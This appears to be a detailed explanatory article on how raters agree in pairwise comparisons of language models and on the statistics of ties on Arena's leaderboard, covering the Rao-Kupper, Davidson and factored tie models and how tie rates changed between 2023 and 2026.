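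People can be almost unanimous when the two options differ greatly in quality. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people chose which of two captions better fitted an image, and any two of them agreed 95 percent of the time on average. The paper attributes this to large differences in quality between the captions.

There is good evidence that judges agree less often when two answers are close in quality. The size of this effect among human judges is less certain, because the steepest declines come from machine judges.

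Judging raters by their agreement on close pairs is risky. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) shows mathematically that when most comparisons are close calls, careful and careless raters produce data that look much the same. If careful raters split 55 to 45 on every pair, two of them will agree 50.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for two people clicking at random. Detecting that difference would take tens of thousands of shared comparisons. If careful raters split 90 to 10, they agree 82 percent of the time, and a few dozen comparisons are enough to tell them from random clickers. So very low agreement, like the alpha of 0.070 in a 2026 study of short stories, doesn't prove that the raters were careless.

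### Is it harder to choose between two good answers?

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gave an early hint that the quality of the answers matters. It examined only pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold on its reward model. The higher the threshold, the less accurately the model predicted which answer people had chosen.

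They listed three possible explanations for this. Sophisticated answers may be harder to tell apart, the reward model had seen few excellent answers in training, and two answers that both score highly will usually have similar scores. Only the first would be an effect of answer quality on the people judging. The second applies only to the reward model, and the third concerns how close the two answers are in quality.

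Similar scores alone could have a large effect on agreement. If scores follow a bell curve, two answers drawn from the top tenth are on average less than half as far apart as two drawn from the whole range. Anyone who selects good answers therefore also selects close pairs, unless they take steps to prevent it.

Raters who grade one answer at a time don't have to choose between two close ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) used this method, with two Korean speakers grading each answer independently. They gave the same grade 52.2 percent of the time and differed by two points or more about 17 percent of the time. They commonly agreed when an answer was poor, but often gave different grades to answers that at least one of them thought good.

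The most direct evidence that answer quality affects agreement concerns grades, and raters who disagree about how good the good answers are may still agree in a pairwise comparison. For example, if a strict rater gives two answers a 4 and a 3, and a lenient rater gives them a 5 and a 4, the raters disagree on both grades but agree on which answer is better.

Two studies of training data kept the score gap between paired answers fixed while varying how good both answers were. *AIR* (2025) compared pairs of high-scoring answers, such as a 9 and a 7, with pairs of low-scoring answers the same distance apart, such as a 3 and a 1. Models trained on the high-scoring pairs scored 9.35 points higher overall across a set of benchmarks. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) compared 2,000 pairs of good answers with 2,000 pairs of bad ones, where both answers in a pair had the same score. For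 each of two base models, the choice of pairs changed the trained model's length-adjusted win rate by less than a point. The good pairs gave the higher win rate for one base model, and the bad pairs did for the other.

Both results are about the performance of the trained model, so they don't show how agreement changes when both answers are good. A pair of excellent answers can be useful for training even if people often disagree about which is better, because the model learns to write an excellent answer whichever one it copies.

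*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the right design. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 carry out 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, labeled excellent, good and intermediate, by changing its instructions on things like depth of analysis and precision. Practicing lawyers then compared the results and could not call a tie. As a check, GPT-5.4 judged 100 pairs for each step in quality. It preferred excellent to good 69 times and good to intermediate 67 times.

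By that measure, the step from good to excellent is about the same size as the step from intermediate to good. If lawyers agreed less about the higher step, the higher quality of the documents would be a likely reason. Overall, each lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2 percent of the time, but this figure pools all the comparisons, so it doesn't show whether agreement differed between the two steps. The lawyers usually saw different versions of the documents, so the figure measures agreement about which level was better, not about two particular texts.

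The design has other weaknesses for this purpose. With 100 judgments per step, each of GPT-5.4's win rates could be off by about nine points, so the steps may not be equal. The better documents also tended to be longer, and the researchers estimate that about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for them was associated with length. If length differed more at one step than at the other, a difference in agreement might be due to length rather than level.

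Yang and colleagues also tried other ways of creating the levels, and some, such as using models of different sizes, led to much higher agreement in their checks, up to 90 percent. They picked a harder version so that the comparisons wouldn't be trivial. Anyone who builds a test set makes a choice like this, and the agreement rate depends on it.

To test whether the overall quality of two answers affects agreement separately from the gap between them, researchers need a measure of the gap that doesn't come from the same kind of vote. If they define the gap as the share of people who prefer the better answer, the gap already determines how much raters agree on that pair, so overall quality can't make any difference. They could instead take an excellent answer and a mediocre answer to the same question, and add the same factual error to a copy of each. Raters would compare each original with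 its altered copy. If they agreed less about the excellent pair, that would suggest that overall quality itself affects agreement. The test would be imperfect, because an error may stand out more in an answer that has no others.

For now, the evidence better supports the explanation that people disagree about good answers because the answers are close in quality, rather than because high quality itself makes judging harder. Closeness can vary from prompt to prompt, so if this explanation is right, people should still agree on prompts where one strong model does clearly better than the other. If high quality were the cause, judging would be harder in every comparison between strong models.

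### Why near-tied models can still produce high agreement

Most of these studies sorted comparisons by how close the models were overall. But agreement depends on how much the two answers to each item differ in quality, and large differences in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

The agreement formula gives a lower limit for any overall win rate, which applies when every prompt has the same margin.

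| Stronger model's win rate | Model margin | Lowest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.10 | 52% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 62.5% |
| 90% | 0.40 | 82% |

The upper limit is 100 percent in every row. Agreement between raters can reach it even when the two models are evenly matched, if raters are unanimous on every prompt and each model wins half of the prompts. A large gap between models therefore guarantees fairly high agreement, but agreement can be low or high when the gap is small.

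Real comparisons between close models produce agreement well above the minimum. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, GPT-4 and the human raters agreed about 70 percent of the time on the most evenly matched models. Treating GPT-4 as one more rater and all pairs as alike, we would expect that rate if about 82 percent of raters preferred the same answer to each question. Llama 2 and ChatGPT were also almost exactly level, and reliability for that comparison was toward the low end of Meta's range. Even the bottom of that range, 0.37, is well above chance.

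The Reddit summaries give an even cleaner example. Gooding and Mansoor point out that in the original study, the hardest comparisons were between two summaries by the same model, written with a setting that made its output more random. The model margin was therefore zero, but the researchers who compared these summaries still agreed about 65 percent of the time. They agreed about 80 percent of the time on the easiest comparisons, which were between a summary by a weaker model and one written by a person.

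People can agree on which of two answers is better even when the models that wrote them are equally strong. The same model may write a good summary on one attempt and a worse one on the next, and readers will notice. Some of the agreement among people comparing near-tied models must come from this chance variation.

Some of it may also come from real differences between the models. In the MT-Bench data, GPT-3.5 won 63.8 percent of its comparisons in math, while Vicuna-13B, a small open model, won 18.0 percent. In the humanities, the figures were 53.8 and 47.5 percent. Vicuna was much weaker overall, but someone who tested them only on humanities questions could have concluded that they were nearly equal.

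An evaluator can test whether near-tied models have different strengths by having both answer the same prompts again and collecting new votes. If model A tends to win the same prompts as before, it is better at those prompts and is the better choice for similar work. If the winners change at random, the votes reflected differences between individual answers and are little help in predicting which model will do better next time.

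## Offering a tie option and scoring the ties

Raters can record that they can't tell two answers apart only if the designer of the comparison gives them a tie option. Whoever analyzes the votes then decides how to score a vote for neither model. On Arena, that scoring decision alone changes the gap between the top model and an older one from 249 points to 356.

### What each form records

In a forced-choice comparison, raters must pick a winner even when they see no difference. Suppose raters judge 2,000 pairs of answers. They see no difference in 500 pairs, and in the other 1,500 they prefer model A's answer 825 times and model B's 675 times, so A wins 55 percent of those pairs. If raters have to guess on the 500 ties, A gains about 250 more wins, for a total of 1,075, or 53.75 percent of all pairs. The guesses shrink A's lead and add noise, making the standard error of A's win rate about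 16 percent larger than if raters had a tie button and each tie counted as half a win.

Some of those picks may reflect slight preferences, though, which a tie button would hide. Meta's *Llama 2* raters had to pick a winner even when they could barely tell two responses apart, and the reward models predicted those picks slightly better than chance. The raters may have noticed small but real differences in quality, or followed a habit, such as picking the longer answer when they had no other reason to choose.

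A single tie button spares raters from guessing, but it is also the quickest way to finish a hard comparison, and raters differ in how often they use it that way. A tie may also mean either that the answers are equally good in every way the rater cares about or that each is better in a different way. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes a contest between chatbots in Basque that used a form that could separate these cases. Participants could give a preference on content and on language quality, and on overall quality when no clear winner emerged. A chatbot that gives more informative answers in clumsy Basque can then win on content and lose on language.

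Arena added its "both are bad" button on 29 April 2023, within a week of the first votes in its public log. Of the votes that Chen and colleagues studied, which run to August 2024, 18.7 percent were plain ties and 17.0 percent were "both are bad". A site with one tie button would probably have recorded about 36 percent ties, with no way to tell that nearly half of them were for two bad answers. When a form has both buttons, a plain tie suggests that both answers were acceptable, though a voter can still choose it for two equally poor ones.

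The shares of "tie" and "both are bad" votes can also change separately. On pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed, Chen and colleagues found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of plain ties stayed flat. Among voters who picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model won about as often at the end of the period as at the start. With a single button for both kinds of vote, the rise would have wrongly suggested that the models were becoming harder to tell apart.

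A graded scale records the most information. The analyst can decide afterwards what counts as a tie, for instance by treating "slightly better" as one. But one rater's "slightly better" may be another's "much better". The ordinary Bradley-Terry model also uses only the winner of each comparison, so the analyst must either discard the grades or fit a more complicated model.

### Dropping ties or counting them as half a win

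The simplest way to score ties is to delete them. The other common rule gives each model half a win. The two rules can be compared with a short derivation, in which *q* is the share of decisive votes that model A wins and *t* is the tie rate, including any "both are bad" votes. A wins (1 − *t*)*q* of all votes outright and gets half of the ties, so its win rate is

(1 − *t*)*q* + *t*/2

Subtracting one half gives the model margin:

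margin with half-wins = (1 − *t*) × (*q* − ½)

Counting each tie as half a win multiplies the margin, *q* − ½, by 1 − *t*, where *q* is A's share of decisive votes and *t* is the share of all votes that are ties. If A wins 55 percent of decisive votes and a quarter of all votes are ties, the margin falls from 0.05 to 0.0375. On Arena's scale, the gap between the models falls from 35 points to 26. A's win rate is then 53.75 percent, the same as if voters had been forced to choose and had guessed at random instead of voting for a tie, because a random guess counts as half a win on average.

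For close models, the gap in points shrinks by nearly the same factor as the margin. When one model is far ahead, the gap shrinks by a larger factor than the margin. If A wins 90 percent of decisive votes and a quarter of votes are ties, the gap falls by more than a third, from 382 points to 241.

Both rules are valid, but they measure different things. Dropping ties shows how often people prefer A when they see a difference. Counting each tie as half a win also takes into account how often they see one. Suppose A wins 55 percent of decisive votes in two studies, with a tie rate of 5 percent in the first and 90 percent in the second. If ties are dropped, the Elo gap is 35 points in both. If they count as half-wins, it is 33 points in the first and 3 or 4 in the second. Someone thinking of switching from B to A would probably care about this difference, because A wins 95 more prompts per thousand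 than it loses in the first study and only 10 more in the second.

The weakness of counting ties as half-wins is that the gap between two models changes whenever the tie rate does, whatever the cause. Chen and colleagues followed fourteen pairs of unchanged models, in which the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. If plain ties stayed at 19 percent and the stronger model won two thirds of decisive votes, roughly the averages in their data, half-win scoring would put the stronger model 77 points ahead at first and 68 points ahead later. Leaving ties out would give a gap of 120 points both times. The half-win gap shrinks because voters have become more willing to reject both answers, not because the models have become more alike.

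Readers can apply either rule if a study publishes its counts of wins, losses, plain ties and "both are bad" votes, but a study that publishes only a win rate should state which rule it used.

### The same leaderboard with and without ties

Arena offers its text leaderboard with ties counted or excluded. On 18 November 2026, the top model, from Google, had 1,526 points with ties counted and 1,550 with ties excluded. A Llama 3 model from Meta had 1,277 with ties counted and 1,194 with ties excluded.

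| | Ties counted | Ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Top model | 1,526 ± 10 | 1,550 ± 13 |
| Llama 3 model | 1,277 ± 4 | 1,194 ± 6 |
| Gap | 249 | 356 |
| Win rate that the gap predicts | 81% | 89% |

The first gap is 0.70 times the second. This is roughly what the formula suggests, since 77 percent of the top model's votes and 66 percent of the Llama 3 model's were decisive. The match need not be exact, because the scores depend on comparisons with hundreds of other models, each with its own tie rate. The predicted win rate of 81 percent includes half of the ties, while the 89 percent is a share of decisive votes only.

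Excluding ties widens the gap between the two models, but it also leaves fewer votes, so the confidence intervals widen by roughly as much and the models are no easier to tell apart.

Excluding ties also barely changes the order at the top. The first eight places are the same in both versions. An Anthropic model moves from eleventh to ninth, but it was only one point behind the two models it passes, so their scores were never clearly different. Excluding ties mostly stretches the scale around a score of about 1,445, so models above that score tend to gain points and models below it tend to lose them. A score from one version therefore can't be compared with a score from the other.

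### Predicting ties with a threshold

The Bradley-Terry model cannot predict a tie, because its probabilities that A wins and that B wins add up to one. LMArena says its published ranking software fits this model along with an extension for features such as style. Statisticians developed alternatives decades ago that also predict ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tested two of these on Arena's votes and proposed an extension.

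Each chatbot has a strength of 10^(*s*/400), where *s* is its score. If A's strength is *a* and B's is *b*, the probability that A wins under the Bradley-Terry model is *a*/(*a* + *b*).

Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, starts from a rater who perceives the difference between two answers with some random error. The rater names a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold η, and otherwise calls a tie. With ν = e^η, this gives

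P(A wins) = *a* / (*a* + ν*b*)

P(B wins) = *b* / (ν*a* + *b*)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)*ab* / [(*a* + ν*b*)(ν*a* + *b*)]

If ν is 1, the threshold is zero and the formulas reduce to Bradley-Terry. If two equal chatbots tie 25 percent of the time, ν must be 5/3, which corresponds to a threshold of about 89 points on Arena's scale.

Davidson's model, from 1970, has no threshold of this kind. It rests on a principle about choice: offering a tie shouldn't change the odds between A and B among people who still pick one of them. Here ν is again a number that sets how common ties are, but it can take any positive value:

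P(A wins) = *a* / (*a* + *b* + ν√(*ab*))

P(B wins) = *b* / (*a* + *b* + ν√(*ab*))

P(tie) = ν√(*ab*) / (*a* + *b* + ν√(*ab*))

Dividing the first line by the second gives *a*/*b*, whatever the value of ν. So if Davidson's model is right, the decisive votes alone give the correct gap. In Rao and Kupper's model, however, the threshold removes a larger share of the weaker chatbot's wins than of the stronger one's, so the remaining votes make the gap look larger than it is.

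The table shows each model's predictions for two chatbots 100 points apart, with ν set so that two equal chatbots would tie 25 percent of the time.

| | Rao and Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger chatbot wins | 51.6% | 48.5% |
| Weaker chatbot wins | 25.2% | 27.3% |
| Tie | 23.2% | 24.2% |
| Gap that an analyst finds by dropping ties | 124 points | 100 points |
| Gap that an analyst finds by counting half-wins | 94 points | 75 points |

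Whether dropping ties distorts the gap therefore depends on why people call ties, and Arena's votes provide little evidence about which account is better. Ameli and colleagues used log loss to measure how well each model predicted individual votes. Log loss is lower when a model gives more probability to what happened, and it was 1.0095 for Rao and Kupper's model and 1.0100 for Davidson's.

Davidson's formulas amount to two steps, deciding whether there is a tie and then, if there isn't, deciding who wins. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, use a similar design for comparisons by an AI judge. The first step is whether the judge mentions a feature, and the second is which item it favors on that feature. They assume that the judge mentions a feature more often when the items differ more on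 it, so a judge's not mentioning it is evidence that the items are similar. Ties are the same kind of evidence in both of the older models. A pair with many ties is probably close, and an analyst who drops the ties loses that information. It is doubtful how useful the information is on Arena, because the gap between two language models' ratings is a poor guide to how often they tie.

The formulas can be used without human raters. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) applies both formulas to results recorded as 1 or 0, where two systems tie when both succeed or both fail.

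For someone who only wants a ranking, the choice of tie model may hardly matter. *ORAV* (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate video with sound, tried Davidson's model, Rao and Kupper's model, and Bradley-Terry with half-wins. It also varied which test items to include and whether to keep cases where the verdict changed when the two outputs swapped places. The order of the systems was the same in all 12 combinations.

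### Letting the tie rate vary between pairs

Both older models use one value of ν for every pair, so they predict the same tie rate for any two pairs of chatbots with the same gap. This isn't true on Arena. Ameli and colleagues found that a single value of ν predicted ties badly in a set of about 1.37 million votes on 129 chatbots, where 20.4 percent of the votes were ties.

The obvious remedy is a separate threshold for each pair, but the data contained 3,455 pairs, and many of these thresholds would mostly fit noise. The *factored tie model* builds the thresholds from a smaller set of numbers. Each chatbot *i* gets a list **g**ᵢ of *k* numbers, which the computer estimates from the votes, and a list **φ**ᵢ of *k* fixed numbers, which come from a cosine formula. The threshold for chatbots *i* and *j* is

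ηᵢⱼ = **g**ᵢ · **φ**ⱼ + **g**ⱼ · **φ**ᵢ

where the dot means multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding up the results. Each chatbot adds its own contribution to the threshold. Ameli and colleagues rejected a version that multiplied the contributions, because one chatbot with a low value would then drag down the threshold for every pair it was in.

The next table gives their results for Rao and Kupper's model with different values of *k*. The tie error is the typical difference between the predicted and actual number of ties for a pair, with more weight on pairs with more votes.

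| *k* | Parameters | Tie error, data used for fitting | Tie error, held-out data | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the 1967 model) | 130 | 103.5 | 67.4 | 1.0095 |
| 1 | 258 | 99.2 | 74.3 | 1.0106 |
| 10 | 1,419 | 23.1 | 32.1 | 1.0055 |
| 20 | 2,709 | 16.8 | 66.4 | 1.0050 |

With *k* = 10, the tie error falls by more than three quarters on the data used for fitting and by about half on the held-out tenth. With *k* = 20, the error on the fitting data falls further, but the held-out error returns to its original level because the extra parameters fit noise in the sample.

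Ameli and colleagues describe the gain as two orders of magnitude, but they measured it by comparing each chatbot's predicted and actual tie rates across all its opponents. The new model can match these overall rates more easily because it has separate tie parameters for each chatbot. For individual pairs, the error fell by a factor of six at most.

The log loss barely changes. Converted to a probability, it means the original model gave the actual outcome of a vote a typical chance of 36.4 percent, and the factored model 36.6 percent. Knowing which two chatbots are competing does little to help predict whether a particular visitor will call a tie.

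The choice of model also barely changes the rankings. Ameli and colleagues fitted 30 versions of the three models, and any two versions put at least 98 percent of pairs of chatbots in the same order. The top places were especially stable. The factored model is useful for forecasting how many ties a comparison will produce, for instance when planning how many votes to collect, but it gives little reason to distrust a ranking that counts each tie as half a win.

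The threshold for calling a tie can also vary between judges. *EigenBench* (2025), in which language models judge one another's behavior, uses Davidson's model with a separate tie parameter for each judge. Separate parameters would suit a study with a few raters who each judge hundreds of pairs. They would be hard to estimate on Arena, where Chen and colleagues counted fewer than four votes per voter identifier on average.

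### Using "both are bad" to measure absolute quality

None of these methods makes use of the difference between a plain tie and "both are bad". Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, extended Rao and Kupper's model to do so. They trained a language model to read a prompt and predict how strong each chatbot would be on that prompt, as well as how likely a tie would be. They then added an imaginary "bad" chatbot with a fixed strength of 1. The chance of a "both are bad" vote is

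P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + *a* + *b*)

If A and B both have a strength of 3, voters should reject both answers 14 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if both have a strength of 9. The Bradley-Terry model treats these two cases as identical because the chatbots are equally strong in each. The option to reject both answers therefore gives the scores an absolute meaning, so they can rise when every chatbot improves.

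Frick and colleagues used this version in a system that sent each prompt to the chatbot with the highest predicted strength. The system's best version scored 1,389 on Arena, 25 points more than the best single chatbot available to it. The trial didn't compare different ways of handling ties, so the extra button may have contributed little to the gain.

Changes in voters' standards distort an absolute score. People rejected unchanged models more and more often, so those models would lose strength on this scale. Chen and colleagues propose correcting for this by measuring the monthly change on pairs that don't include the model in question and subtracting it. This reduced the average upward trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The correction works only if the site keeps some old models in circulation.

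### What happens when ratings ignore draws

Every scoring rule so far, except dropping ties, treats a tie as some evidence that two models are close. Tang and colleagues tested this by checking whether ratings that ignore draws, their word for ties, predict future votes better. They used three sets of Arena votes: 106,000 on text chatbots, 24,000 on search assistants and 30,000 on models that can read images. Draws made up between 30 and 40 percent of each set.

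Tang and colleagues went through the votes in order. Before looking at each one, they used the current ratings to predict a win, a loss or a draw, choosing a draw when the two models' chances of winning were close enough. They then updated the ratings based on the actual vote. A draw normally moves points from the higher-rated model to the lower-rated one. In the second condition, they did not update the ratings after a draw, but they still had to predict it.

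They repeated this with four rating systems: Elo; an online version of Bradley-Terry; Glicko-2, which also tracks how uncertain each rating is; and TrueSkill, Microsoft's system for matching players on Xbox Live. Ignoring draws improved prediction accuracy in all four.

| Rating system | Average relative gain in accuracy from ignoring draws |
|---|---|
| Elo | 3.0% |
| Bradley-Terry, online | 1.1% |
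| Glicko-2 | 0.7% |
| TrueSkill | 0.5% |

These gains are small, and the accuracies are low. For example, online Bradley-Terry went from predicting 46.3 percent of votes correctly to 47.3 percent for the search assistants, and from 47.0 to 47.5 percent for the models that read images.

The experiment was otherwise careful. Tang and colleagues chose the cutoff for predicting a draw using ratings that included draws, which should have favored the usual method. As a control, they skipped the same number of updates at random, and accuracy didn't improve. Ratings that ignored draws also usually predicted the winner better when draws weren't an allowed answer. A change of scale can't explain that, because the prediction then depends only on which model has the higher rating.

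A draw on Arena seems to be poor evidence that two models are equally strong, and moving their ratings closer together after a draw does slightly more harm than good. Tang and colleagues suspect that the prompt causes many draws, for instance by being so easy that any model could answer it.

The result shows that one way of using draws is worse than ignoring them, not that draws contain no information. Tang and colleagues didn't test Rao and Kupper's model or Davidson's, which also link ties to closeness but don't simply pull two ratings together. They also didn't test a tie parameter that depends on the prompt, like the one Frick and colleagues use, which would fit Tang and colleagues' explanation better.

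It is also weak evidence about how Arena should calculate its current leaderboard. The four systems in the experiment adjust ratings after each vote, so a recent draw can temporarily make a rating less accurate. Elo, the simplest of them, had the most room to improve by ignoring draws. Arena no longer rates models this way, and the top models are in almost the same order on both versions of its leaderboard.

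## Whether ties become more common as models improve

Arena voters named no winner in about 24 percent of their votes on the leading models of 2026, compared with roughly 32 to 38 percent for most models released in 2024. These counts don't clearly support the common and sensible expectation that ties will increase as models improve because voters will more often have to choose between two good answers. However, the counts include "both are bad" votes, so ties between two good answers could still have become more common.

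### Tie rates from the leaderboard

Arena doesn't publish a tie rate for each model, but anyone can work one out by comparing the vote counts on its full text leaderboard with those on the ties-excluded version. On 18 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon, the top model, had 4,273 votes with ties counted and 3,309 without them. The difference of 964 votes gives a tie rate of 22.6 percent.

The table shows the same subtraction for other models. The model names come from Arena's overview page for the same day and were matched to the vote counts by company, price and score.

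| Model | Released | Votes with ties | Votes without ties | Tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | 2023 | 2,391 | 1,647 | 31.1% |
| GPT-4 (March version) | 2023 | 54,173 | 37,236 | 31.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 38,492 | 25,547 | 33.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Early 2024 | 194,909 | 133,332 | 31.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | Early 2024 | 156,876 | 103,844 | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o (May version) | Mid-2024 | 112,881 | 74,322 | 34.2% |
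| Llama 3.1 70B | Mid-2024 | 55,240 | 34,840 | 36.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Late 2024 | 39,406 | 24,444 | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Early 2025 | 18,524 | 12,504 | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mid-2025 | 124,742 | 91,037 | 27.0% |
| GPT-5 (High) | Mid-2025 | 31,648 | 23,375 | 26.1% |
| GPT-5.1 (High) | Late 2025 | 41,389 | 29,799 | 28.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 2026 | 84,375 | 64,350 | 23.7% |
| Muse Wonder | 2026 | 12,696 | 9,426 | 25.8% |
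| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2026 | 4,273 | 3,309 | 22.6% |

Tie rates rose from about 31 percent for the earliest models to 38 percent for some models from late 2024, and then fell. The top fifteen models of November 2026 all have tie rates between 22.6 and 25.8 percent. Chance can't explain a fall this large, because the uncertainty is about 1.3 points for Gemini 4 Carbon and half a point or less for most of the others.

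Release dates are only a rough guide to when people voted. A model collects votes as long as the site keeps it in circulation, so the figure for Claude 3 Opus may mix votes from several periods. If tie rates changed sharply at some point, the table would blur the change.

### Plain ties and "both are bad" votes

Arena's ties-excluded version almost certainly drops "both are bad" votes as well as plain ties. In the log that Chen and colleagues studied, which ends in August 2024, plain ties make up about 19 percent of votes, and the two kinds together make up 36 percent. Models from 2024 lose 32 to 38 percent of their votes in the ties-excluded version, which fits the combined figure.

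Better models should produce fewer pairs of bad answers, which would lower the combined rate of ties and "both bad" votes even if voters called more ties between good answers.

Chen and colleagues report the share of each verdict on pairs of unchanged models for the whole study period and for 2024 alone. Subtraction gives the shares for 2023, though rounding could shift them by about a percentage point.

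| Period | One answer wins | Tie | Both are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to December 2023 | 68% | 16% | 16% |
| January to August 2024 | 63.5% | 19.3% | 17.2% |

So plain ties did become more common between 2023 and 2024, by about three or four points. On any given pair of models, however, their share stayed flat. Most of the rise therefore probably came from newer pairs, which tied more often than the older ones had. (The estimate of the flat trend is loose enough that a change in voters' habits could account for some of it.)

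This is the best evidence on Arena for the common expectation, but it doesn't show why the newer pairs tied more. Both answers may have been good more often, or the two models may have been closer in strength or more alike.

There is less evidence for later votes. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a release of 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. The data have separate labels for "tie" and "both bad", but the post doesn't give the number of votes for each.

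The leaderboard totals limit how far plain ties could have risen. If voters now name no winner about 24 percent of the time, plain ties can exceed their 2024 level of 19 percent only if "both are bad" votes have fallen from 17 percent to under 5 percent.

A fall that steep would break with the earlier pattern. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the average rating of the models in Arena's battles rose by 245 points. A typical model from the end of that period would be expected to score 78 percent against a typical one from the start, counting ties as half-wins. Yet "both are bad" votes made up 19.4 percent of votes in the first month and 20.6 percent in the last. Chen and colleagues call this a treadmill because voters came to expect more as the answers improved.

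Models may since have improved faster than voters' expectations rose. If so, "both are bad" votes could have become rare and plain ties more common. The total of the two can't show whether this happened or both kinds of vote became less common.

### Do close models tie more often?

Ties would also become more common as models improve if the leading models were getting closer in strength and voters called a tie whenever two models were close. Two analyses of Arena's votes appear to disagree about whether closely matched models tie more often.

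*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) examined pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each. The median tie rate was 11.4 percent across all these pairs and 21.1 percent among near-tied pairs, those with a model margin of 0.10 or less. Pairs with larger margins tended to have fewer ties, with a correlation of −0.575 between tie rate and margin across all the pairs.

These figures come from few pairs. Lee's main sample has 34, of which six are near-tied, and the appendix on ties reports margins that imply even fewer. With 34 pairs, the true correlation is very unlikely to be zero, but it could be anywhere from about −0.3 to −0.8.

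Tang and colleagues sorted 106,000 votes by the gap between the two models' ratings. Voters called draws about equally often whatever the gap, except in the tenth of votes with the widest gaps, where draws were 4 to 11 percent less common.

The prompt was a better predictor of draws. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. A question about the boiling point of water would probably score 0 on both. Draws were about as common as usual at other levels, except on the most subjective prompts, where they were less common.

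Lee and Tang can both be right, partly because they looked at different ranges of gaps in strength between models. Even Rao and Kupper's threshold model predicts that the tie rate hardly changes until one language model is well ahead of the other. The table shows its predictions if equally strong models tie 21.1 percent of the time, as Lee's closely matched pairs did.

| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | Predicted tie rate |
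|---|---|
| 50% | 21.1% |
| 60% | 20.5% |
| 70% | 18.8% |
| 80% | 15.5% |
| 90% | 9.9% |

In Lee's median pair, the stronger model won 82 percent of decisive votes. The formula predicts about 15 percent ties for that pair, not far above the 11.4 percent that Lee found. In Tang and colleagues' votes on text models, the higher-rated model won only about 61 percent of decisive votes, so most of their comparisons were in the range where the predicted tie rate barely changes as models get closer. They could therefore hardly have found a strong effect of closeness on ties.

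Lee also seems to have counted ties differently from Tang and colleagues. Lee's rates are too low to include "both are bad" votes. Nine in ten of Lee's pairs had a tie rate below 22.9 percent, while *TODO* (2024), a paper on training models with ties as a third kind of label, counted 29.4 percent ties in a set of Arena conversations. Draws made up 30 to 40 percent of Tang and colleagues' data, which suggests that they counted both "tie" and "both are bad" votes as draws. A voter can reject two bad answers even if one is much worse, so pooling the votes would weaken any link between draws and closeness.

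Pooling plain ties with "both are bad" votes could also hide some of the effect of easy prompts. Chen and colleagues found that "both are bad" votes were less common on easy prompts, at 14.7 percent compared with 17.1 percent overall. If draws are 1.37 times as common on very easy prompts as their usual 36 percent, they make up about 49 percent of votes there. Subtracting about 15 points for "both are bad" leaves 34 points of plain ties, nearly double their usual share. This estimate is rough because the two papers define an easy prompt differently, but it supports the idea behind the common expectation, that people call more ties when both models can easily do what they ask.

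The analyses also differ in what they average. Lee's correlation compares pairs of models, each with hundreds of votes, so differences between prompts largely cancel out. Tang and colleagues tried to predict single votes, which depend heavily on what the voter asked. How close two models are can therefore explain much of the difference between pairs while helping very little to predict a single vote.

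Some of the apparent effect of closeness on ties may come from similarity between the models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) sorted pairs in the log that ends in August 2024 by how the models were related. Voters called ties on 44 percent of comparisons between versions of the same model, 43 percent of those between different sizes from one generation (such as Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B), and 35 percent of those between unrelated models.

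Related models usually have similar scores, so Bakshi and colleagues also grouped pairs whose scores were about equally close and compared them within each group. Different sizes of a model still tied more often than unrelated models in every group, and different versions did in three of the four groups. Models whose answers used similar wording also tied more often. Voters have little reason to prefer one of two chatbots that give almost the same answer, however strong the chatbots are overall.

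Voters can still tell two models apart when the tie rate is high. Llama 3 70B won 64.7 percent of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, more than the 60.3 percent predicted from their results against other models. When two models give nearly identical answers, voters may call a tie on most prompts but agree about the few details that differ.

### Why the total fell after 2024

The fall in the combined tie rate doesn't seem to depend mainly on how good each model is. Some newer models have about the same Arena score as models from 2024, but far fewer of their votes are ties.

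| Approximate score | Model from 2024 | Tie rate | Newer model | Tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,351 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (September version) | 35.3% | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 24.0% |
| 1,336–1,340 | Llama 3.1 405B (BF16) | 34.6% | Granite 4.2 30B | 24.4% |
| 1,303–1,304 | Qwen2.5-72B | 38.0% | Granite 4.1 8B | 22.2% |

The newer models in this table are rated roughly 175 to 220 points below Gemini 4 Carbon, yet their tie rates are within two percentage points of its rate. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rated between them at 1,436 points, has a tie rate of 24.3 percent. Some models are exceptions, such as Inception AI's Mercury 2, at 30 percent. But for most of these models, the tie rate seems to depend more on when people voted than on how strong the model was.

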